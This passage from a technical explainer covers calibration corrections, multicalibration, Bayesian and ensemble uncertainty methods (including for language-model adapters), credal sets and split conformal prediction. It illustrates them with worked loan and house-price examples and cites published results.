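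*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives that it grows as the cube root of the number of test cases $n$. With that many bins, the error in the estimate shrinks only as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many cases.

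*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on tabular data. One was the constant forecaster, which ignored its input and always returned the overall frequency of each class. It had the best average rank on a measure related to ECE.

In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend comparing corrections by the change in Brier score. A correction uses only the model's output and cannot make it better at telling cases apart, so if the Brier score improves, calibration must have improved. The score also penalizes a correction that flattens useful differences between cases, as the constant forecast does.

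### Three ways to correct a probability

*Temperature scaling* adjusts all probabilities with one number, the temperature $T$. For a yes-or-no question, the developer converts the probability $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, divides by $T$, and converts the result back:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

For example, a confidence of 95% has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by $T = 2$ gives 1.47, which corresponds to 81%. The same temperature turns 60% into 55%. Temperatures above 1 pull probabilities towards 50% and suit an overconfident model, while temperatures below 1 push them towards 0% or 100%. For instance, $T = 0.6$ turns 95% into 99.3%. The developer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest *log-loss* on the calibration set. Log-loss is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability given to the true answer, and is another proper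 scoring rule. With more than two classes, she divides the log-probability of each class by $T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, which doesn't change which class is most probable.

A single temperature $T$ is easy to estimate from little data, but it could not have corrected the conjecture forecasts. All of the forecasts were at least 50%, so their log-odds were zero or more, and dividing by a positive $T$ cannot make those log-odds negative. Even a very large $T$ would only have brought the forecasts close to 50%.

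*Platt scaling* adds a shift. It multiplies the log-odds by $\alpha$ and then adds $\beta$:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(\alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta\right).$$

The developer again chooses both numbers to minimise log-loss. Values of about $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = -3.2$ fit the five bands of conjectures reasonably well, turning 52.5% into about 5% and 82.5% into about 29%. The developer would have to check whether these values also fit a new batch of conjectures.

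Some software, including the popular scikit-learn library, applies the same formula to the probability instead of its log-odds. Berta and colleagues tested scikit-learn's approach and found that it made many older tabular models worse, while the log-odds version was among the three best methods overall for yes-or-no tasks.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher stated confidence should never lead to a lower corrected one. Among all step functions $m$ that never decrease, it finds the one with the smallest squared error, $\sum_i (y_i - m(p_i))^2$. The usual algorithm goes through the cases in order of confidence. Wherever the success rate falls, it pools the neighbouring cases and gives them their common rate. Applied to the five bands, it would leave the first three rates, 4.8%, 5.3% and 17.6%, unchanged. The rate then falls from 37.5% for eight problems to 0% for one, so the algorithm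 would pool those nine and give each 3/9, or 33.3%.

This flexibility suits large calibration sets and irregular errors, such as a model that is overconfident near 60% and underconfident near 90%. On small sets, the steps can fit noise. They also give the same probability to cases the model scored differently, which discards part of the ranking. *Centred* isotonic regression joins the middles of the steps with straight lines and did better than ordinary isotonic regression in Berta and colleagues' tests.

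Correcting probabilities is harder with many classes because there are more quantities to estimate. Berta and colleagues found that matrix scaling, which fits a weight for every pair of classes, hardly improved on a single temperature unless they suitably penalised large weights. With such penalties, it was the best method on average. For classifiers with 1,000 image categories, however, matrix scaling was too slow to fit, and most methods that corrected each category separately made the predictions worse.

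### How current classifiers err

Recent tests give mixed results on whether neural networks are systematically overconfident. Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that the networks of the time were, and many accounts still present this as a general fact about neural networks.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image classifiers such as ConvNeXt were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. After temperature scaling, ConvNeXt had the lower ECE, at 0.016 compared with 0.021 for the older model. Isotonic regression did better still on these photographs, but temperature scaling was more reliable on four sets of medical images, one of which had only 780 pictures.

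Language models can instead be strongly overconfident. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators and needed temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0 to correct this. A fitted temperature cut their ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It did not change which posts the models were least sure about, so a platform that sends those posts to human reviewers would still send the same ones.

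Many models for tabular data need little correction. Berta and colleagues scored each method, including leaving the predictions alone, by the share of its rivals it beat. On older tabular models, leaving the predictions alone beat about half of the corrections, and the best correction beat about 60% of its rivals. On yes-or-no image tasks, leaving them alone beat fewer than 20%. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that Platt scaling improved log-loss in only 49.8% of their tests. Beta calibration, a relative of Platt scaling with three adjustable numbers, did so in 67.1%, but strong models such as CatBoost seldom benefited from any correction. Part of the harm may come from the corrected models having less training data, since Manokhin and Grønhaug took their calibration cases out of the training set.

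A correction can also fail because the new cases differ from the calibration set. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) describes models that were right on 98–99% of the validation scans and underconfident about them. The fitted temperatures, between 0.58 and 0.68, raised their confidence. On a harder test set, the correction looked successful by ECE, which fell in eight of nine runs, in one case from 0.062 to 0.031, but the Brier score stayed the same or got slightly worse.

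Hekler and colleagues saw a larger reversal when they corrupted photographs with noise, blur and artificial fog. For a classifier called EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.034 at the most severe level of corruption, compared with no correction. Corruption tends to lower accuracy more than confidence, so a model that starts out underconfident can tolerate some corruption before it becomes overconfident. Temperature scaling removes that initial underconfidence.

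### Calibration within groups

Every method so far treats all cases with the same stated probability alike. Loan Model A's 10% was right on average for the borrowers who received it, but too low for those with high debts, including the applicant. None of the three corrections could fix this, because their only input is the stated probability.

A developer can ask for calibration within each group instead. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced *multicalibration*, which requires it for a whole collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups at once, including groups that overlap. For every group $S$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every predicted value $v$, the people in $S$ who receive $v$ must have an average probability within a tolerance $\alpha$ of $v$:

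$$\Bigl|\,v - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,y_i \mid i \in S,\; p_i = v\,\bigr]\Bigr| \le \alpha .$$

The definition exempts a small fraction of people whose combination of group and prediction is too rare to judge. To satisfy the definition, an algorithm looks for a group and a predicted value where the average outcome doesn't match the prediction, shifts those predictions, and repeats until it finds no more mismatches. If the bank's groups include borrowers with high debts, the algorithm finds the 100 whose predictions are too low and raises those predictions from 10% to 25%. The applicant's estimate is then 25%, the same as Roth and colleagues' procedure reached by reconciling Models A and B.

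Under ordinary calibration, a lender could give everybody in a poor community the community's average probability of repayment. The scores would be calibrated for that community, but its most reliable members would miss out on loans they would have repaid. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues wanted to prevent this. Multicalibration does so if a group in the collection identifies those members. The collection might, for example, include every group that a combination of four recorded attributes can define. Multicalibration need not reduce accuracy, because the algorithm can start from any existing model without increasing its squared error.

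For an individual, this means that her predicted probability is right on average among people with the same prediction in each listed group she belongs to, but it is still not a probability for her alone. Calibration for every conceivable group would amount to a perfect prediction for each person, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note is unattainable from a small sample. Somebody therefore has to choose the groups, and can define them only by traits that were recorded.

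More groups also require more data. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) relies on a large enough sample for each combination of group and prediction range. The bank's calibration set of 1,500 loans would contain about 75 from a group that makes up 5% of borrowers. If those loans were spread evenly over ten ranges, each range would have seven or eight. A range with a true risk of 10% would then have about one default and a range with a true risk of 25% about two, so the bank could hardly tell them apart.

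*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that multicalibration needs about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ cases in the worst case to bring the calibration error down to $\varepsilon$, while ordinary calibration needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Halving the error thus takes eight times as many cases for multicalibration and four times as many for ordinary calibration. If the number of groups is fixed, multicalibration also needs only on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ cases, but the simple method that achieves this estimates a separate rate for every combination of group memberships, and ten groups can produce 1,024 combinations. According to *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022), the number of cases needed for full multicalibration also grows exponentially with the number of classes.

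An ordinary correction sometimes improves calibration within groups too. In *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), isotonic regression lowered the group calibration error of a model built on US census data from 0.047 to 0.032, but Platt scaling raised it to 0.41. That result covers only one model and one dataset. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites broader experiments in which, on some tasks, methods such as isotonic regression calibrated the groups better than setting data aside for a separate multicalibration step. A bank with 1,500 calibration loans could try isotonic regression and then measure the error in the few groups large enough to judge.

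## Estimating what the model does not know with Bayesian methods and ensembles

A stated risk of 25% can be based on data from thousands of similar borrowers or from hardly any. Calibration corrections use only the stated probability, so they cannot distinguish these cases. Bayesian methods and ensembles measure how much a prediction varies among models that all fit the data reasonably well.

### Keeping more than one model

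Loan Models A and B fit the bank's 1,000 records equally well, but the applicant with the clean record and high debts gets 10% from Model A and 40% from Model B. A Bayesian statistician keeps both models and averages their predictions, which gives 25% if the models have equal weights. The gap between 10% and 40% indicates that the data are not sufficient to determine the right prediction for her.

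The general method does the same with every possible setting of a model's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. The statistician gives each setting $w$ a weight $p(w)$, called the *prior*, for how plausible it is before she looks at the data. She multiplies this by $p(D \mid w)$, the probability that the setting gives to the observed data $D$, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The new weights are the *posterior*:

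$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'} .$$

To predict the outcome $y$ of a new case $x$, she averages the predictions of all settings using these weights. The result is the *posterior predictive distribution*:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw .$$

For the two loan models, the integral is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%. With a prior weight of 0.75 on Model A, it would be 17.5%.

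Nobody can do this sum exactly for a large neural network. If a network had only 300 parameters, and each could take only two values, there would already be about $10^{90}$ settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real networks have millions or billions of parameters that vary continuously, and the integrals have no convenient formula. Practical methods therefore pick a small number $N$ of settings and average their predictions:

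$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, w_n) .$$

### How the approximations pick their settings

The *Laplace approximation* places a bell curve over the parameters of a trained network, centred on their final values. The curve's width in each direction depends on how quickly the fit gets worse as the parameters move that way, so it is wide where the fit hardly changes. Its covariance is $(F + \lambda I)^{-1}$, where $F$ is the curvature of the fit, $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior and $I$ is the identity matrix.

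Suppose a model has one parameter, the log-odds of default in a group where 25 of 100 borrowers defaulted. The best value is −1.10, and the curvature there is 100 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.75. With a negligible prior, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{18.75}$, or 0.23, and the middle 95% of the curve covers default rates from about 17% to 34%. For a model with a million parameters, $F$ has a trillion entries, so developers have to simplify it. The method also assumes that the posterior has a single peak and misses good solutions elsewhere.

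*Variational inference* fixes the shape of the posterior in advance, usually as an independent bell curve for each parameter, and learns the means and widths during training. At each step the program draws a setting from the current curves, measures its fit and adjusts them. If $q$ is the distribution these curves describe, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\bigl[\ln p(D \mid w)\bigr] - \text{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr),$$

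where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the prior. Each parameter now needs two numbers instead of one. Independent curves also cannot represent two parameters that may change only together.

*Monte Carlo dropout* uses dropout, a common training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step to discourage the network from depending on any one of them. The developer leaves dropout on when the network makes predictions, runs it perhaps ten times and averages the results. Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that this can count as a form of variational inference. The method needs no extra training, but the spread of the predictions depends partly on the dropout rate the developer chooses, and at a rate of zero all the runs would agree whatever the data.

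A *deep ensemble* is the simplest method to describe and among the most computationally demanding to run. The developer trains several copies of the network from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. Five members need five times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and five times as much storage. The method assumes that the members will reach different solutions wherever the data allow more than one.

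Researchers disagree about whether ensembles are Bayesian. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) lists them among the non-Bayesian methods, while *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) states that an ensemble in principle samples from the true posterior. The usual recipe seems non-Bayesian, because it states no prior and nothing makes training reach each solution as often as the posterior would require. If the posterior gives one solution 90% of the weight and another 10%, training from random starts might still find them equally often. The averaging formula is the same, however, so an ensemble can roughly approximate a Bayesian prediction.

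Language models are too large for most of these methods in their original form, so developers apply the methods to a *low-rank adapter*. Fine-tuning with an adapter leaves a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving $W_0 + BA$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W_0$ has 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536 entries.

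Any of the methods above can then run on the adapter alone. According to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the Laplace version doesn't change the fine-tuned weights, so a developer can add it to a finished adapter. BLoB learns a bell curve for each entry of $A$, while ScalaBL learns only as many curves per layer as the adapter's rank. TFB adds random noise to a finished adapter and finds the largest amount that barely worsens its fit. Samplawski and colleagues report training times of 5 to 20 minutes, but each prediction from a sampling method takes ten passes through the whole model. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) report that training their variant takes about 1.2 times the resources of training an ordinary adapter and that, in the best case, it cut ECE by 84%.

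Because all of these adapters keep the pretrained weights fixed, they can measure uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning, but not directly about whether it learned a fact such as a person's birthday in pretraining.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Averaging hides how much the members disagree. *Entropy* makes it possible to measure this. For a yes-or-no question with probability $p$, it is

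$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. If $M$ members give probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ with average $\bar p$, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The epistemic part is also called *mutual information*. It is zero when all members give the same probability and grows as they move apart. Consider three members and two loan applicants:

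| Applicant | Members' risks of default | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| B | 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 0.52 bits | 0.48 bits |

For Applicant B, the members' entropies are 0.286, 1 and 0.286, which average 0.52. Both applicants get a 50% risk, but the bank should respond to them differently. For Applicant B, it could collect records of more borrowers like her, since the members disagree about what such borrowers do. For Applicant A, more records of the same kind would probably not help, so the bank would need a new kind of information, such as her income, or have to accept or refuse the risk. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard for choosing which cases to label, for abstaining and for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

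### Tests on familiar and unfamiliar data

A comparison by Ovadia and colleagues made deep ensembles the usual benchmark. They trained networks on photographs, text and advertising records, then changed the test data, for example by applying 16 types of distortion to the photographs at five strengths. Every method became less accurate and gave worse probabilities as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling worked on undistorted photographs but failed on heavily distorted ones. Hekler and colleagues later found the same weakness in newer classifiers. Ensembles of ten networks did best on most measures, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not provide that benefit, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone. Variational inference did best on handwritten digits but was hard to train on larger tasks.

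Ensembles still do well in recent image tests, but even the best-performing method can be unreliable. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared a single network, dropout, a deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble, a cheaper design whose members share most of their weights. On small photographs at the highest level of distortion, the deep ensemble was the most accurate and best calibrated, but it was right only 57.5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.206. The members of BatchEnsemble hardly disagreed, so sharing weights removed most of the information the ensemble was meant to provide.

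For language models, the amount of fine-tuning data matters a lot. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on between 160 and 10,234 examples from Winogrande, a set of two-choice questions that require common sense. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Method | ECE, 160 examples | ECE, 10,234 examples | Log-loss, 160 examples | Log-loss, 10,234 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.294 | 0.076 | 3.433 | 0.465 |
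| Temperature scaling | 0.136 | 0.083 | 0.679 | 0.475 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.290 | 0.077 | 3.323 | 0.464 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 0.269 | 0.062 | 2.860 | 0.436 |
| Laplace | 0.140 | 0.039 | 0.653 | 0.430 |
| BLoB | 0.134 | 0.046 | 0.718 | 0.442 |
| ScalaBL | 0.175 | 0.031 | 0.891 | 0.491 |

Always predicting 50% gives a log-loss of 0.693. With 160 examples, only Laplace and temperature scaling had a lower log-loss, although every method answered at least 68% of the questions correctly. Ensembling and dropout, which had helped on photographs, helped little here. With 10,234 examples, the methods differed little in log-loss. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when fine-tuning data is scarce, and that a developer who mainly wants calibrated probabilities would do better to collect a validation set and fit a temperature.

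That advice is a little too favourable to temperature scaling, because the validation set for these questions had 30,164 labelled cases, and a developer with 160 training examples is unlikely to have that many for validation. However, Laplace raised the ECE of Qwen3-14B from 0.057 to 0.457 on a set of science questions, even though the model still answered 90% of them correctly.

The tests under distribution shift are less conclusive. Samplawski and colleagues added noise to medical scans and used a version of Qwen3 that accepts images to answer questions about them. All methods became much less accurate. Ordinary adapters still had low entropy on their wrong answers, while Laplace, BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB showed much more uncertainty. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

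Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, measured how well each method's uncertainty separated intact inputs from corrupted ones. On CoQA, they corrupted inputs by replacing the passage that a question was about. For Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC was 0.739 using the original model's entropy and 0.830 using the averaged entropy of an ensemble of five adapters. Fine-tuning may explain most of that gain, because Laplace samples around a single adapter reached 0.828. On ARC-Challenge, where they replaced the question and kept the answer options, the ensemble had a clearer advantage over the Laplace method (0.742 versus 0.528).

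*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) describes it as unsettled whether approximate Bayesian averaging systematically improves reliability under shift. It cites a 2021 result by Izmailov and colleagues that a closer approximation to the posterior does not necessarily make a network more robust. Even an accurately computed posterior can be unreliable under shift, because it depends on the modeler's choice of prior and set of models.

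### Wrong priors, wrong models and shared errors

The usual prior for an adapter is a bell curve centred on zero for every parameter. This is convenient, but hardly anyone has a considered belief about the value of one parameter among thousands. Developers often strengthen or weaken the prior until the results on validation data improve. This can work well, but the posterior weights then no longer represent degrees of belief.

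More data reduces the influence of the prior but can make the prediction worse if all the models considered are wrong. Suppose the bank considers only Models A and B, and Model A's average log-loss is lower by 0.001. Over 10,000 loans this favours Model A by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to one. Model A then gets almost all the weight in the Bayesian average, so the applicant's estimate is 10% with almost no uncertainty from model disagreement, although borrowers like her default at 25%. The remedy is to include a better model. In the original 1,000 records, a model that gave each of the four groups its observed default rate would make the data about 100 million times more probable than Model A or Model B does, so it would get nearly all the weight.

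Ensembles have a similar weakness, because members can all be wrong in the same way. In the ovarian tumour study by Barreñada and colleagues, a patient's estimate varied far more when the type of model, the measurements and the hospital changed along with the training sample than when only the sample changed. An ensemble that varied only the random start or the sample would miss most of that variation. Manchingal and colleagues made their five adapters differ in rank, learning rate, training sample and which parts of the model each one changed, but they acknowledge that all five can still share an error from the pretrained model. Disagreement is therefore good evidence that a model's knowledge is limited, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is sufficient.

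### Can the two uncertainties be separated?

The entropy split measures disagreement, which does not always match ignorance. An untrained ensemble whose members all answered 50% would get an epistemic uncertainty of zero. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this among the faults of mutual information, which is not highest under complete ignorance. It also cites work by Tomov and colleagues (2025) in which existing estimators of epistemic uncertainty became nearly random when the outcomes themselves were substantially uncertain. This is a serious concern for loans, since similar borrowers often have different outcomes.

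The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the formula. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* prefers variance to entropy, taking the average of $p_m(1-p_m)$ as the aleatoric part and the variance of the $p_m$ as the epistemic part. For Applicant B these are 0.115 and 0.135, so the epistemic share is 54%, compared with 48% using entropy.

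In practice, aleatoric and epistemic estimates tend to rise and fall together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a 2024 benchmark in which their rank correlation was at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. *Position* (2025) notes that the two have performed about equally well both at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting disagreement between human labellers. It concludes that nobody can separate them exactly.

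*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the small number of ensemble members. If three members are each completely certain of a yes-or-no answer, the total uncertainty is 0 bits when they all agree and 0.92 bits when they split two to one. Values in between are possible only if at least one member is less certain, which adds aleatoric uncertainty. When confidence is high, the number of members therefore limits which combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are possible. The paper proves the exact boundary of these combinations for two classes and conjectures it for more.

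This matters more for large networks, whose predictions tend to be more confident. When Christensen and colleagues increased their image classifiers from 4 million to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of the uncertainty fell to about 20%. The larger networks were still better at detecting unfamiliar classes, so their uncertainty estimates had not become less useful overall. Adding members to the ensemble raised the epistemic share and improved detection.

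An inexact split can still help a developer choose which cases to label. Samplawski and colleagues started with ten labelled examples from a task of matching graphs to equations and repeatedly added the ten that looked most informative. The Bayesian adapters, except Laplace, reached a better log-loss than the ordinary ones. However, the researchers chose examples by disagreement for the Bayesian adapters and by total entropy for the ordinary ones, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the split.

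### Evidential networks

*Evidential networks* are meant to provide the same information with one network in a single pass. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each answer. Evidence of 1 for default and 1 for repayment gives a default risk of 50%, and so does evidence of 50 for each, but the larger amounts indicate much less uncertainty about that estimate.

Critics object that the training labels record what happened but not how much evidence there was. One common training loss averages the squared error over the range of probabilities that the evidence describes. For an event that happens half the time, this average is 0.333 with evidence of 1 and 1, and 0.252 with evidence of 50 and 50. Training therefore favours more evidence whether the network has seen two such borrowers or two thousand. The developer has to add a penalty to stop the evidence from growing, and the reported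 amount then depends heavily on the penalty's size. The output is therefore not a count of similar cases, though it may still rank familiar cases above unfamiliar ones, which a developer can test.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

*Credal* methods keep the ensemble members' predictions as a set instead of averaging them. An answer's lower probability is the lowest that any member gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. For the risk of default, both are 50% for Applicant A, while they are 5% and 95% for Applicant B.

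Manchingal and colleagues use these bounds to decide when a system should give a single answer. It does so only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. Otherwise it returns all the answers it cannot rule out. If three members estimate the risk of default at 95%, 90% and 60%, the lower probability of default is 60% and the upper probability of repayment is 40%, so the system answers "will default". If the last estimate is 45% instead, the lower probability of default is 45% and the upper probability of repayment is 55%, so the system returns both answers, although the average risk is still 77%.

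They tested the rule on three language models with five adapters each. On multiple-choice questions, the models committed 73–91% of the time and were right in 89–98% of those cases. When a misleading passage replaced the supporting one, commitment fell from 87–92% to 65–71%. On CoQA, where the models wrote their own answers, it fell from 31–48% to 4–8%. For Gemma, the lower probability also detected corrupted inputs better than the averaged ensemble did on every dataset. On TriviaQA with a passage, its AUROC was 0.882, compared with 0.723 for mutual information. For Qwen2.5-7B, mutual information did better.

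The rule has no threshold to tune, but the number of ensemble members plays a similar role, because adding a member can widen the bounds but never narrow them. On CoQA with Gemma, the rule's trade-off between answering more questions and being right more often lay on the averaged ensemble's curve, so its main contribution is to choose when to stop answering. The bounds also carry no guarantee. They contained the observed accuracy in 24 of 30 confidence bins, and most of the misses were in the most confident bins.

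There is little independent evidence on how credal methods compare with the alternatives. *probly* (2026) reports that all but one of the earlier benchmarks tested only one way of representing uncertainty, and that the exception covered abstention and unfamiliar inputs. Its own benchmark tests credal sets and distributions over probabilities on the same tasks, including choosing which cases to label.

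### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends largely on the developer's access to the model. If she can reach a language model only through a company's interface, she cannot retrain it or sample its parameters. She can still compare several sampled answers, as semantic entropy does, or fit a temperature if the interface returns probabilities. If she has a trained adapter and its weights, she can apply a Laplace approximation or TFB without retraining the adapter.

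If she can train models herself, five separate networks are a sensible starting point for small image or tabular tasks. For a language model with only a few hundred fine-tuning examples, BLoB or Laplace seems a better choice than an ensemble of similar adapters, based on the results on Winogrande, provided she checks the log-loss on held-out cases. When examples are plentiful and new cases resemble the old ones, a single model with a fitted temperature may be enough.

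Which number to use depends on the decision. A bank that sets interest rates on thousands of loans can use the average probability. A bank deciding which records to buy next should look for disagreement among the ensemble members, and attribution methods can help identify the features behind it. A system that must either answer or pass the case to a person can base its cut-off on how bad an error would be. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −9 and passing the case on scores 0, Manchingal and colleagues' rule requires the lowest probability from any member to be at least 9/(1 + 9), or 90%. Members at 95%, 93% and 88% average 92%, but the system would still pass the case to a person because the lowest is below 90%.

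## Building prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Manchingal and colleagues' rule returns several answers when the models in an ensemble disagree, but a user cannot know in advance how often those sets will contain the true answer. *Conformal prediction* lets a developer choose a minimum for that frequency, such as 90%. It works with any finished model, and the prediction sets will contain the true answer at least that often if new cases resemble the calibration cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a book on the method, describes it as requiring no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. But the guarantee holds only on average, and it can fail badly when new cases differ from the calibration cases.

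### The procedure

The most common version, *split* conformal prediction, uses a calibration set kept out of training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present it as a short recipe:

1. Choose a score $s(x, y)$ that is higher the worse an answer $y$ fits an input $x$, according to the model.
2. Compute the score of the true answer for each of the $n$ calibration cases.
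3. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$ and take the $k$-th smallest score as the threshold $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, keep every answer whose score is no higher than $\hat q$.

Suppose a bank's model gives each borrower a probability of paying on time, paying late and defaulting. An answer's score is 1 minus its probability. The bank has 19 calibration loans and accepts a miss rate of 10%, so $k = 20 \times 0.9 = 18$. The scores of the true answers, from lowest to highest, are 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.24, 0.28, 0.31, 0.37, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63, 0.72 and 0.91. The 18th is 0.72, so the bank keeps every answer with a probability of at least 28%.

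| Applicant | On time | Late | Default | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 85% | 10% | 5% | On time |
| D | 55% | 30% | 15% | On time, late |
| E | 36% | 33% | 31% | All three |

With only eight calibration loans, $k$ would be 9. There is no ninth score, so the threshold becomes infinite and every set contains all three answers. For a 90% target, the sets can exclude answers only when there are at least nine calibration cases.

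### Why the guarantee holds

The proof needs only *exchangeability*, the assumption that the calibration cases and the new case could come in any order without changing their joint distribution. The bank fixes the model before it looks at any of these 20 loans, so the 20 scores of the true answers are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new loan's score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st (smallest) to 20th. If it ranks between 1st and 18th, at most 17 calibration scores lie below it, so it doesn't exceed the 18th smallest calibration score and the set contains the true answer. If it ranks 19th or 20th, the set misses the true answer. The probability of coverage is therefore 18/20, or 90%. In general it is $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$ because $k$ is rounded up, and exceeds $1-\alpha$ by at most $1/(n+1)$. Ties can only raise the coverage.

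This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. If the scores were random numbers, the sets would still reach 90% coverage, but each of the three answers would appear in about 90% of the sets, regardless of the applicant. The choice of score therefore determines whether the sets are useful.

### Choosing the score

The simplest score for a classifier is one minus the probability it assigns to an answer. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this score gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard cases too rarely and easy ones too often. For example, if a model gives each of five possible answers a probability of 20%, none reaches the bank's minimum of 28%, so the set is empty and cannot contain the correct answer.

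*Adaptive prediction sets* address this by scoring each answer by its own probability plus those of all the answers ranked above it. For Applicant D, the scores are 0.55 for "on time", 0.85 for "late" and 1 for "default". The method adds answers to the set, most probable first, until their total probability reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, Applicant D gets two answers, Applicant C gets one, and the case with five equal probabilities gets four. No set is empty, because the method includes the answer that reaches the threshold.

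For regression, the prediction set is an interval. The simplest score is the size of the error, $|y - \hat f(x)|$, where $\hat f(x)$ is the prediction. This gives every house the same margin, say $30,000 either way, although the price of a mansion is usually harder to predict than that of a small flat. To vary the margin, the developer can divide the error by an estimate of the uncertainty, such as the spread of an ensemble's predictions. If the prediction is $210,000, the spread is $15,000 and the threshold is 2, the interval runs from $180,000 to $240,000. Conformal prediction thus turns the ensemble's spread, which has no coverage guarantee of its own, into an interval that has one.

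Angelopoulos and Bates usually prefer *conformalized quantile regression*. The developer trains a model to predict two prices for each house, one that the true price should fall below 5% of the time and one that it should fall below 95% of the time. For the upper one, the training loss charges 19 times as much per dollar for predicting too low as for predicting too high. Call the two predictions $\hat t_{0.05}(x)$ and $\hat t_{0.95}(x)$. The score is

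$$s(x,y) = \max\bigl\{\hat t_{0.05}(x) - y,\;\; y - \hat t_{0.95}(x)\bigr\},$$

which is positive if the true price lies outside the two predictions and negative if it lies between them. The interval is $[\hat t_{0.05}(x) - \hat q,\; \hat t_{0.95}(x) + \hat q]$. If the model predicts $180,000 and $240,000 and the threshold is $12,000, the interval becomes $168,000 to $252,000. A negative threshold would narrow it. This method adds the same correction to every interval, but the original widths already differ from house to house.

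All these methods require the program to check every possible answer or calculate an interval directly, so free-text answers from a language model need a different method.

### What 90% means for one case

Suppose 90% of applicants are easy to predict and their sets contain the true answer 97% of the time, while the sets for the other 10% contain it only 27% of the time. Average coverage is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 27% = 90%, as guaranteed, but an applicant in the harder group gets a set labelled "90%" that misses the true answer 73% of the time.

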